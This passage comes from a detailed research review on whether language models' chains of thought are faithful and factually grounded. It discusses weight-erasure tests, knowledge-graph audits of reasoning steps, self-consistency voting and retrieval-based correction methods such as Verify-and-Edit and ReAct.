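| Gemma 3 4B, ARC Easy | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| Gemma 3 4B, OpenBookQA | 34 of 233 (15%) | 25 of 191 (13%) |
| Gemma 3 4B, StrategyQA | 0 of 83 | 0 of 83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC Easy | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, OpenBookQA | 16 of 54 (30%) | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, StrategyQA | 12 of 68 (18%) | 47 of 56 (84%) |

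Most eligible Llama chains therefore contained at least one step whose content mattered to the answer, even though they did not acknowledge the professor. On StrategyQA, no Gemma chain passed either test. A general claim that chains are or are not informative would be wrong for one of these two small models.

### What a pass proves

A chain passes if erasing any one of its steps changes the answer, and the chains in Tutek and colleagues' experiment averaged six to nine steps. Erasing a single step changed the answer only 8% to 32% of the time, well below the pass rates for whole chains. Some chains may also pass by chance. A typical erasure changed about 3% of answers to other questions from the same set. If each erasure had the same 3% chance of changing the answer at random, an eight-step chain would have a 22% chance of passing. Most of the reported pass rates are well above that, but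 the lowest are not.

The rate also depends on how strongly the researchers erase. In trial runs on 30 StrategyQA questions, 7% of the chains from Llama 3 8B passed at the weakest setting and 97% at the strongest. The strongest setting also changed the model's answers to 40% of other questions. Tutek and colleagues chose the strongest setting that left about 95% of the answers to other questions intact, which is sensible, but a different threshold would have given different rates.

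Related facts are a harder problem. Erasing the sentence about Nutbush City Limits might also weaken what the model knows about Tina Turner's children. The answer would then change even if the model had never used the composer step. Tutek and colleagues checked the altered model on 20 other questions and a general exam, but these tests would probably not reveal such local damage.

Finally, FUR keeps only the questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain. It therefore tests whether a chain describes knowledge that the model could use without it, and provides little evidence about the cases in which the model needed the chain most. An erasure that leaves the answer unchanged is also inconclusive, because it may not have worked or the model may have had another way to reach the answer. So Tutek and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided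 that the changes in answers came from valid erasures.

### Training a model to pass the tests

If tests on the text and tests on the weights measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in both directions in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled 40 chains per question, scored them with one test, and trained the model either to prefer the best chain to the worst or to imitate the best. They used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with questions from OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

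The test on the weights replaces FUR's strict score with a continuous one, the share of steps whose erasure changes the answer. If erasing only one of a chain's eight steps changes the answer, the chain gets full marks on the strict score but 0.125 on the continuous one.

Training on a text test improved the weight score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the weight score improved the text scores in 47 of 55 cases, and Sun and colleagues recommend the weight score as the more reliable target. That count excludes one run, Llama trained by imitation on LogiQA, in which four of the five text scores fell. With that run included, the figure is 48 of 60, or 80%, slightly below the 83% for training on a text test. The results support a link between the two kinds of test but give little reason to prefer one over the other.

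The gains were also small. On OpenBookQA, erasing a step changed the answer for 14% to 22% of steps before training, and training directly on the weight score added about five percentage points on average. The chains that improved most also differed between the two kinds of test. In one comparison, at most three of the 20 chains with the largest gains in weight score were in the top 20 for any text test. Text scores tended to rise when the reasoning agreed better with the answer, while weight scores tended to rise when the chain relied more explicitly on a relevant fact. In OpenBookQA, however, the prompt supplied that fact, so relying on it more explicitly is not clear evidence that the chain better reports remembered knowledge.

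Even the text tests did not always agree. In 8 of 12 cases, training models to change their answers when a chain contained a mistake made them less stable under harmless paraphrase. The weight test is also hard to use widely because it takes about 20 minutes per question on one high-end processor, compared with less than six seconds for the tests that edit the chain.

### How much a chain may leave out

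*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* tries to measure how much a chain of thought omits. For each step, the paper identifies the earlier steps that logically support it, and measures how much the model's prediction depends on those steps and how much on the rest of the chain. If *D*₁ is the dependence on the rest of the chain and *D*₂ the dependence on the logical support, the undisclosed share of the dependence is *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂). This makes faithfulness a matter of degree, but it covers only dependence on earlier written steps, so it misses any fact that the model recalls from its weights and never writes down.

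How much the chain omits also depends on the task. A LessWrong commenter discussing *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argues that a model can use an easy hint without writing anything, but long reasoning in which each step builds on the last has to go through the chain. If so, results from planted hints are weak evidence about hard problems. The argument is less reassuring for factual questions with one or two hops, because current models can answer many of them from memory.

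The two views disagree more about what an explanation has to include than about the experiments. Zaman and Srivastava suggest, as a practical standard, that an explanation should include enough detail for an outside observer to arrive at the same prediction. The mercury chain meets this standard because anyone who accepts its claim about viscosity will also answer yes. Under the stricter view, the chain should also mention the professor's hint, because without the hint the same model had relied on the opposite claim about viscosity.

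## The view that the chain fails for want of facts: checking its steps against a knowledge graph

The two chains about a sea of mercury disagree about mercury's viscosity, which anyone could look up. The third view of the written chain is that models reason well enough but make factual errors like this one, and that one wrong fact makes the steps that build on it unreliable. If so, the remedy is to retrieve the facts while the model reasons.

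In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) argue that a model can write out its steps, explore several lines of reasoning or criticise its own draft, but none of these brings in verified outside evidence, so the result still depends on what the model learned in training. This view is common among people who build graph methods. Training a model to reason does not seem to supply missing facts either. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B made more false statements in long answers than their counterparts without such training, on all six sets of questions. That does not prove that the training caused the difference. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found no comparison in 58 sources that establishes, under matched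 conditions, that a given intervention improves reasoning while making facts less reliable.

If chains of thought fail because the model lacks facts, the model should recognise sound reasoning in chains it is given, and the errors in its own chains should be mostly factual. Nguyen and colleagues tested both predictions in 2024 on six models of the previous generation, including ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and Llama 2.

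### Recognising a valid path

They kept only questions that needed at least two hops, which left 1,421 from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another set of questions that can be answered from Freebase. They changed each question's SPARQL query so that it returned the triples it used and then traced a path through those triples from an entity in the question to the answer.

For the recognition test, they spoiled each valid path in three ways: replacing entities at random, shuffling the triples, or substituting a path from a different question. The model received the question, the correct answer and one path, and had to classify the path as valid or invalid.

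Without worked examples in the prompt, Vicuna 33B correctly judged 92.8% of the CWQ paths, ChatGPT 89.9%, and Qwen 7B, the weakest model, 74.8%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that language models have enough knowledge to reason.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Each is an average over four kinds of path, three of them invalid, so a model that always answered "no" would score 75%. Llama 2 70B scored 78.0% but accepted only 18.8% of the valid paths. Vicuna accepted 83.5% of them and ChatGPT 70.3%, so their scores are more convincing.

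The test also requires less factual knowledge than the conclusion suggests. In a valid path, each triple starts from the entity where the last one ended, so a model can detect a shuffled path from its form. A path from another question is usually unrelated to the stated answer. Only the random replacements test facts, and even these can be detectable by form, because a random entity can break the links between triples. A model could therefore do well mainly by reading carefully. Good performance fits the first half of the diagnosis, that models can tell good reasoning from bad, but does not show that they have the facts needed to write their own chains.

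Writing out reasoning did not reliably help with this task. When the prompt included worked examples with reasoning, all six models did worse than with no examples, and Llama 2 fell to 47.8%.

### Matching a written chain to the graph

In the second test, the models wrote their own chains. Five examples in the prompt showed the required format, with numbered steps and then the answer. A program checked each response as follows:

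1. It turns every triple in the graph into a short sentence, and then into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents the sentence's meaning. It does the same with each step of the chain.
2. For each step, it retrieves the ten triples whose embeddings are most similar.
3. It scores each of the ten by the formula below and keeps the best.
4. If the best score for any step is below 0.7, the chain contains a factual error.
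5. If every step passes, the program checks that each triple starts where the previous one ended. If one does not, the chain is incoherent.
6. If the chain is coherent, the program checks the final answer.

The score in the third step is

*s* = (*τ* + *ε*ₕ + *ε*ₜ) / 3,

where *τ* is the similarity between the two embeddings, and *ε*ₕ and *ε*ₜ measure how fully the names of the triple's first and second entities appear in the written step, from 0 to 1.

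Suppose a model writes "Carole King composed Nutbush City Limits", and the closest triple is (Nutbush City Limits, composer, Tina Turner). The sentences are alike, so let their similarity be 0.8. The song title matches completely, which gives 1.0, and the name Tina Turner hardly matches, which gives 0.2. The score is (0.8 + 1.0 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.67, and the program correctly reports a factual error.

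But the margin is small. If the similarity were 0.9, the score would be 0.70 and the false step would pass, because an average lets two strong matches make up for a wrong name. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) describes a newer checker, GraphRail, which compares triples field by field and takes the lowest score instead of the average, so a step with the wrong composer would fail however well the other fields matched.

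### Answers and reasoning compared

The table shows the answer and reasoning scores for both sets of questions. Each is an F1 score, which combines the percentage of successes among all responses with the percentage among only those that followed the format and did not decline to answer. The gap is the answer score minus the reasoning score.

| Model | CWQ answers | CWQ reasoning | CWQ gap | GrailQA answers | GrailQA reasoning | GrailQA gap |
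|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.45 | 25.18 | 11.27 | 16.35 | 2.12 | 14.23 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.52 | 19.38 | 13.14 | 13.35 | 1.63 | 11.72 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.39 | 27.38 | 13.01 | 18.83 | 2.13 | 16.70 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.50 | 15.92 | 28.58 | 18.26 | 0.95 | 17.31 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.80 | 33.98 | 15.82 | 22.05 | 2.88 | 19.17 |
| ChatGPT | 49.85 | 37.13 | 12.72 | 23.69 | 4.17 | 19.52 |

The average gap was 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 on GrailQA. Without Vicuna, the CWQ average would be about 13. Oddly, Vicuna was the best model at recognising valid paths but the worst at writing them. If the matcher handled Vicuna's output fairly, recognising sound reasoning and producing it are quite separate abilities.

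Nguyen and colleagues also claim that the gap grows with model size, and suggest that larger models may be able to answer without having to reason. The gap does grow with size in their GrailQA results, but not in their CWQ results. On CWQ, Vicuna, which is mid-sized among the models tested, has the largest gap, and ChatGPT, which they list as the largest model (OpenAI never confirmed its size), has the second-smallest.

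Even the GrailQA trend is weak evidence about reasoning. The reasoning scores there are so close to zero that the gap nearly equals the answer score, and larger models answered more questions correctly. As a share of the answer score, the gap was 87% for Mistral and 82% for ChatGPT on GrailQA, compared with 31% for Mistral and 26% for ChatGPT, the lowest of the six, on CWQ. Larger models may still skip the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues' experiments with shortened chains suggest, but this table is not good evidence for it.

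Factual errors accounted for most of the failed chains, as the diagnosis predicts. However, the program tests a chain for coherence only if it passes the factual check, so it records a chain with both faults as a factual error. This inflates the share of factual errors, and the published breakdown does not show by how much.

### What the matcher gets wrong

Two doctoral students judged 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ chains by hand. They agreed with 95.4% of the program's acceptances, but the program accepted only 83.9% of the chains they considered faithful, so it was too strict. If those rates held for the whole set, the students would have accepted about 41% of ChatGPT's chains instead of the program's 36%. ChatGPT answered correctly in 48% of its responses, so the gap between correct answers and accepted chains would shrink from roughly 12 points to 7. A sample of 100 is too small for a precise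 correction, but the published gap for ChatGPT is probably too large.

The students also compared the chains with the dataset's reference paths, not with facts outside the dataset. Their agreement with the program therefore shows that it does what its designers intended, but not that the steps it rejects are false.

Some of them are true. One question asks where the author of *The Story of My Life* died. ChatGPT wrote that Helen Keller wrote the book and that she died in Connecticut. The reference answer is Easton, Connecticut. The program matched the second step to the triple about Easton, with a score of 0.57, and recorded a factual error, although the step is accurate and only less specific than the triple.

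The matcher can also be too lenient. ChatGPT answered Barbados when asked where Rihanna was raised, and the program matched its step to a triple about her nationality, although being raised in a country is different from being its citizen. Nguyen and colleagues list this as correct reasoning with an incorrect answer, because the reference answer is Saint Michael, a parish of Barbados. But by their own definition, a chain with a wrong answer cannot be faithful.

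In a third case, the question asks for the currency of the country where the Brazilian cruzado was used. ChatGPT wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989, then that Brazil was the country that used it, and answered with the Brazilian real. Neither step is false, but the chain never states that Brazil now uses the real. The program rejected the chain because its path stops at Brazil. The model presumably supplied the missing fact from memory, as we would expect on the first view of the chain, and adding verified facts to the two written steps would not have changed that.

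The graph itself causes further errors. To save space, Nguyen and colleagues merged the small graphs returned by the test questions' queries and searched those instead of all of Freebase. A true step can fail the check because Freebase lacks the fact or because no test question needed it. This is more likely when a model takes an unusual but valid route to the answer.

The matcher may also explain part of the low GrailQA reasoning scores, which range from 1% to 4%. Liu and colleagues point out that many entities in knowledge graphs have no readable name, only a code such as m.0f4vbz, which no model will write in an English sentence. If the entity scores zero as a result, the step fails even when the other two parts match perfectly, because its score is only 0.67. Nobody has measured how often this happened in the audit, and the human check covered only CWQ. Many of the chains were surely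 wrong anyway, since the models answered at most 24% of the GrailQA questions correctly.

Even a perfect matcher would measure whether the graph supports the chain's steps, not whether the chain reflects how the model reached its answer. A failed chain does give weak evidence about that process, because a correct answer after a false step suggests that the answer did not depend on the step. But the step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have been lucky.

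### The gap in later models

More recent audits use different questions, sources and judges, so their figures cannot be added to the table above. But they show that correct answers still often come with faulty steps.

Jeon and colleagues examined Search-R1, a 2025 system that writes its own search queries as it reasons. People reviewed 500 chains for each of three sets of multi-hop questions, starting from labels that a language model had proposed.

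| Question set | Correct answer (%) | Correct answer and no faulty step (%) | Share of correct answers with no faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56.2 | 45.2 | 80.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 38.8 | 17.4 | 44.9 |
| MuSiQue | 11.2 | 6.2 | 56.3 |

On HotpotQA, the first two columns differ by 11 points, close to ChatGPT's gap on CWQ. On 2WikiMultihopQA, more than half of the correct answers came with at least one faulty step. A common fault in all three sets was a claim that no retrieved evidence supported. Jeon and colleagues call such claims hallucinations, although a model could have remembered a true fact that its search did not find.

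GraphRail, an automatic checker, converts the question, the retrieved documents and the reasoning into triples and compares all three. This lets it distinguish evidence the search missed from evidence the model ignored. With a small model extracting the triples, it caught 96% of the faulty HotpotQA chains, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1-mini acting as a judge. But only 58% of the chains it flagged were faulty. Since about 55% of the chains in the hand-checked sample were faulty, flagging every chain would have been right nearly as often. Checking free text against triples remains difficult two years after the first audit.

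In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label every step in 437 chains from ten models, including versions of Gemini and GPT. The models received the relevant passages with each question. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, one that the passages did not support, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. Pham and colleagues chose chains on which automatic judges disagreed, so the rate for ordinary chains may be quite different.

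*Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compares the reasoning that GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 use to check scientific claims with an expert's. GPT-5 often took a different path from the expert, but many of its paths were relevant, sufficient and consistent with the evidence. An audit with only a few reference paths would reject them, and this problem may well grow as models learn more ways to reach an answer.

The gap that Nguyen and colleagues found also appears in newer models, but none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so its size in those models is unknown.

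### How much missing facts explain

The diagnosis also includes the claim that wrong facts in the chain cause wrong answers. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested this on 2,000 mostly single-hop questions. The study sampled 100 chains per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the facts in each chain, and used a model with web search to check every fact.

On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, chains with only correct facts led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference could come from the questions, because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared chains with and without false facts for the same question. They plotted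 the accuracy of the chains with false facts against that of the chains without them, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean no effect. False facts were still associated with wrong answers, but much more weakly than the first comparison suggests.

The practical gain was also modest. Choosing only chains that mentioned facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and requiring all those facts to be correct added about one more percentage point, bringing it to 31.3%. The effect could be larger on multi-hop questions like those in CWQ, because this method discarded bad chains without correcting them and single-hop questions have few later steps for an error to affect.

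Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested longer chains of facts in *Omanic*. They wrote 967 four-hop questions that each included a calculation, drawing partly on Wikidata triples, and also asked the models each sub-question separately. When a model could answer all four sub-questions, writing a chain of thought raised its accuracy on the full question by 21.9 points. When it got three of them wrong, the chain of thought made no difference. This is good evidence that a chain of thought cannot make up for missing knowledge.

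Errors spread from step to step, but less than the diagnosis implies. Without written reasoning, the models got the last sub-question wrong 33.0% of the time when they relied on their own earlier answers and 28.3% of the time when given the correct ones, so most errors on the last step did not come from earlier mistakes. Knowing the facts was also not enough, since models that could answer every sub-question still answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without a chain.

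How much facts matter also depends on the subject. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) checked the steps of small Qwen models against medical textbooks. On four of five sets of medical questions, accuracy correlated more strongly with the correctness of the facts than with how far each step moved the model towards the right answer. These correlations come from a few versions of two models, but they support the view that chains fail for lack of facts in a field where a question often depends on one specialised fact.

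Models can make factual errors even when the facts they need are in the prompt, so missing facts do not explain every error. In Detkov and colleagues' experiment, models given facts about invented names nearly stopped making such errors on questions of up to three hops. Pham and colleagues used real names and ordinary passages from Wikipedia. In an automatic review of a larger set of their chains, at least 97% of the faults on multi-hop questions involved mishandled evidence. The models invented details, contradicted the passage, attached a fact to the wrong person, or reported that information was missing when it was there.

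## Whether voting over many chains helps

Some factual slips happen in only one attempt. A model that attaches a fact to the wrong person in one chain may get it right in the next, so self-consistency, a majority vote over several chains, is a cheap remedy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method. The model answers the same question *m* times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and the program returns

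*â* = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*),

where *a*ᵢ is the answer at the end of chain *i*, and 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*) equals 1 if that answer is *a* and 0 otherwise.

He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *Rethinking with Retrieval*, use the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and three possible chains:

1. Aristotle died in 2000 and the first laptop dates from 1980, so yes.
2. Aristotle died in 322 BC and the first laptop dates from 2000, so no.
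3. Aristotle died in 322 BC and the first laptop dates from 1980, so no.

"No" wins two votes to one, but the two chains that led to it disagree about the laptop. The formula adds up the answers and discards the chains, so no single chain explains the winning answer. A program could show the user one of the winning chains, but the vote provides no basis for choosing between the second and the third.

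With 40 chains per question, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. The gain was smaller on StrategyQA (75.3% to 81.6%). Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the chain. This made almost no difference (74.1% on GSM8K), because the model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong chains.

*Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023) argues that voting discards the information in the intermediate steps. Its method instead gives all the chains to another model, which combines their facts and writes one answer with one explanation. This gives the user an explanation to read, but the explanation is itself a new chain, and it is as uncertain as before whether the answer depends on it.

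### Errors that win the vote

Suppose each chain has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others. The majority of five chains is then right 68% of the time. If each chain has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding more chains lowers that further. Voting therefore makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is correct. For example, if a model is asked to name the children of a song's composer and reliably recalls the wrong composer, the vote will return the wrong person's children.

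In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared the expected accuracy of one chain with that of a vote over 64 chains on each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on a few questions outweighed small losses on many.

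Much of this follows from the models' low accuracy. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of questions, and a single chain does better on questions where a wrong answer reliably wins the vote, because it is occasionally right. With a model that answers most questions correctly, voting would do worse than a single chain on far fewer questions. Bahuguna tested only small models that weren't trained in reasoning, and Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

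More worryingly, answers were often wrong even when most chains agreed. When at least three quarters of the chains agreed, Qwen's winning answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Writing out the reasoning seems to make agreement somewhat more reliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA Diamond. Answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 39% of the time without chain-of-thought prompting and 28% with it, although part of that improvement reflects higher overall accuracy.

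In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in its most likely response and in all 15 further samples. They call this a self-consistent error. On two sets of factual questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Voting can therefore correct a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes.

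The same pattern appears in more capable models. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on reworded versions of financial questions. A filter that accepted only consistent answers kept 90% of the data but also 60% of the errors. Of those errors, 77.7% were the same wrong answer in every version.

### Whether the chains themselves improve

Voting could still be useful for explanation if the chains behind a winning answer were better than average. The audit by Nguyen and colleagues, which matches written steps to Freebase, seems to support this. With what they call self-consistency, ChatGPT's answer score on CWQ rose from 49.85 to 51.74 and its reasoning score from 37.13 to 40.73, so the gap between them narrowed from 12.72 to 11.01 points. But on GrailQA, the gap widened slightly, from 19.52 to 20.11 points.

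But Nguyen and colleagues obtained these scores by sampling four outputs and reporting the maximum performance among them, not by voting. If they chose the best of four complete runs, ordinary variation between runs would raise the score. If they chose the best output for each question, they needed the correct answers, which a user does not have. Either way, the higher reasoning score measures the best of several attempts, so we can infer little from it about the chains that a vote would favour.

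In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) looked at process faithfulness instead. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 chains each. Mehta scored the chains with a version of the early answering test, in which the model receives the bare problem and must reply with only a number. A chain counts as faithful if its answer differs from that direct answer.

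| Model | Accuracy (%) with 1 / 5 / 20 chains | Faithfulness score with 1 / 5 / 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 / 90 / 86 | 0.540 / 0.510 / 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 / 74.3 / 74.3 | 0.270 / 0.891 / 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98 / 99 / 98 | 0.440 / 0.476 / 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81 / 86 / 83 | 0.260 / 0.212 / 0.217 |

Mehta concludes that the effect of voting depends on the model. GPT-5.2 gains accuracy while its faithfulness stays about the same, and Claude loses a little accuracy while its faithfulness more than triples.

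Claude's jump is hard to believe, because the number of chains should not affect this score at all. Let *e* be the direct answer to a problem and *a*ᵢ the answer of chain *i*. With *N* chains, the score for the problem is

*S*ₙ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ ≠ *e*).

The prompt and the degree of randomness are the same for every chain, so each chain has the same probability of differing from *e*. The expected score equals that probability whether *N* is 1, 5 or 20, and more chains only make the estimate more precise. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise of 0.62 either, since the standard error of Claude's single-chain score is about 0.04.

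Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks and second-guesses correct answers when it has to produce several lines of reasoning. But the paper reports 26 calls to the model per problem (1 + 5 + 20), so each chain apparently came from a separate request, and the other chains could not have influenced it.

The figures suggest that the direct answers changed between runs, or that the program read them differently. In the single-chain run, 78 chains were right and only 27 of the 100 differed from the direct answer, so at least 51 direct answers must have been right. In the five-chain run, only about 11% of chains matched the direct answer. If the direct answers had stayed the same, Claude's chains would have been right at most about a fifth of the time on those 51 problems, which hardly fits a vote that was right on 74% of all problems. The program that extracts answers may be the cause, because it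 takes the last number in a reply if it finds no phrase it recognises. The accuracy of 74.3% is also odd, because it cannot be a share of 100 problems, and another of Mehta's tables implies 74.

GPT-5.2's flat score is also not evidence about voting, because a flat score is what we would expect from the experiment's design. A better experiment would compare the chains that voted for the winning answer with those that voted for other answers.

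GPT-5.2's accuracy improved significantly with 5 chains, but with 20 it was not significantly better than with one. This fits *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), which reports that the gains for modern models level off early and sometimes reverse. Mehta also gives an example in which voting replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The problem asks how much someone who makes $12 an hour earns for 50 minutes of work. The single chain correctly gave $10, but five chains gave $10, $12, $12, $12 and $10, so the vote returned $12.

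### Weighting the votes by retrieved evidence

Since a model's own probabilities do not separate its good chains from its bad ones, He and colleagues used outside evidence. Their method lets each chain *R*ᵢ vote with a weight *f*(*R*ᵢ), which measures how well retrieved facts support it:

*â* = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*) *f*(*R*ᵢ).

For StrategyQA, the program searches Wikipedia for each sentence in the chain and keeps the most similar paragraph. One model scores how similar the paragraph is to the sentence (*M*), and another scores how strongly the paragraph supports (*E*) and contradicts (*C*) the sentence. The sentence contributes *M* − *C* if *M* is above 0.5, and *E* − *C* otherwise. The chain's weight is the sum of these contributions over its factual sentences.

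Suppose that every sentence about Aristotle or laptops has a similarity of 0.8 to the paragraph found for it, and that a false date has a contradiction score of 0.9, which is subtracted. A true sentence then contributes 0.8 and a false one 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so a chain with the false death date weighs 0.7 and a chain with both dates right weighs 1.6. If two chains date Aristotle's death to 2000 and one has both dates right, a plain vote returns "yes" by two to one, but the weighted vote returns "no" by 1.6 to 1.4. With three false chains against one good one, "yes" wins the weighted vote by 2.1 to 1.6, even though the program has retrieved the paragraph with the correct date. Because the evidence only changes the chains' weights, an error that appears in enough chains still wins, and the method cannot return a right answer that no chain contains.

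With GPT-3, the method raised accuracy on StrategyQA from 73.36% for plain voting to 77.73%. On questions about dates, with Wikidata as the source, accuracy rose from 37.28% to 39.05%. The test sets are small, and the gains are ten more correct answers out of 229 and three more out of 169.

The choice of search query mattered a great deal. When He and colleagues searched with the original question instead of the sentences in the chain, accuracy on StrategyQA was 73.36%, the same as with plain voting. A chain can therefore be useful as a list of things to look up, even if its facts are wrong or the answer does not depend on it.

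He et al. also tried returning the single best-supported chain with its answer, without a vote. Using evidence paragraphs supplied with StrategyQA, this gave 76.86% accuracy, compared with 79.91% for the weighted vote, so a user who wants one chain to go with the answer loses about three percentage points of accuracy. But the chain is better supported, with an average score of 50.02% compared with 38.73% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. He et al. call this score faithfulness, but it comes from a model that compares the written facts with the evidence, so it measures how well the evidence supports those facts.

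### Looking facts up only when the chains disagree

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Verify-and-Edit*, use retrieval to correct a chain, and use the vote to decide when a correction is needed. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes five chains. If a majority agree on an answer, the program returns it without looking anything up.
2. Otherwise, the program takes a chain for the most consistent answer and has the model write a question that would check each of its sentences.
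3. It searches for each question, and the model answers from the results.
4. Those answers replace the original sentences, and the model answers the original question again from the edited chain.

The wording of the checking questions matters. A model asked for the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961 might write that this president is John Kennedy. Searching for Kennedy's birthday would return information about the wrong president, so the checking question should be which president was born on that date.

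On a difficult set of 250 HotpotQA questions, Verify-and-Edit with Google search raised GPT-3's accuracy from 31.2% for plain voting to 37.7%. Accuracy reached 56.8% with paragraphs supplied by the dataset, which included the ones needed, so finding the right text was a major obstacle. Two volunteers compared 50 pairs of chains and judged the edited chain more factual in 53% of cases and the unedited one in 17%, but their agreement was only moderately better than chance.

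The program edited only about 40% of the answers, which saves money. Zhao and colleagues found that editing more of them reduced accuracy, because retrieval introduced errors into chains that were already right. But they acknowledge that the method depends on disagreement among the chains to separate right answers from wrong ones. If all five chains name the same wrong composer for a song, the program doesn't look it up.

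*Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (2024) measured this weakness on questions where the model's knowledge was out of date. The disagreement test triggered an edit in only 37% of cases, compared with 95% for the paper's own method, EditCoT. The comparison comes from EditCoT's developers and covers only the decision to edit, but it does test the situation in which a model is confident and wrong.

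When a model repeats the same error across its chains, a second model could reveal the error by disagreeing. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This check may work less well for the strongest models, because *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* found that different model families shared many of their consistent errors and that combining models did not remove them.

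Retrieval can also create a shared error. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a study of agents that answer financial questions, put wrong figures into the retrieved passages. Five samples agreed about as often as they did with clean passages (0.59 compared with 0.55), but accuracy fell to zero because they all read the same wrong number. Checking the answers against those passages flagged only 35% of them. With a check against an independent source, 77% were flagged.

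## KD-CoT: correcting each step with a retrieved answer

KD-CoT checks each step of a chain before the model writes the next one. This makes it a retrieval loop, a procedure that alternates between reasoning and fetching facts more than once per question. Verify-and-Edit looks facts up only after the model has finished the chain, when an early mistake may already have misdirected every later step.

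### Retrieving between steps

KD-CoT takes its format from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had PaLM alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is free text about what to do next. An action is a command to search for a Wikipedia page, find a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. An observation is the text that comes back, such as the first five sentences of the page. For HotpotQA, the prompt included six handwritten examples of this process.

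ReAct answered 27.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly, slightly fewer than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting (29.4%). It did better than chain-of-thought on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia (60.9% compared with 56.3%). To find out why looking things up had not helped on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method and classified them by hand.

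| | ReAct | Chain of thought without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of right answers** | | |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 6% | 14% |
| **Share of wrong answers** | | |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning errors | 47% | 16% |
| Searches that found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Right answer, worded differently from the official one | 29% | 28% |

Invented facts were the largest cause of failure without retrieval. ReAct eliminated them from the sampled failures, but other errors replaced them. If the samples are representative, reasoning errors caused wrong answers on about 11% of all HotpotQA questions without retrieval and 34% with it, and failed searches caused wrong answers on another 17%. The model often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues blame the rigid format, which leaves the model less freedom in how to reason. These results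 are some evidence against the view that chains fail because they lack facts, since the answers didn't improve when the facts did.

The best result on HotpotQA, 35.1%, came from combining ReAct with ordinary chains of thought, which relied on the model's memory. When ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the program used a vote over 21 of these chains instead.

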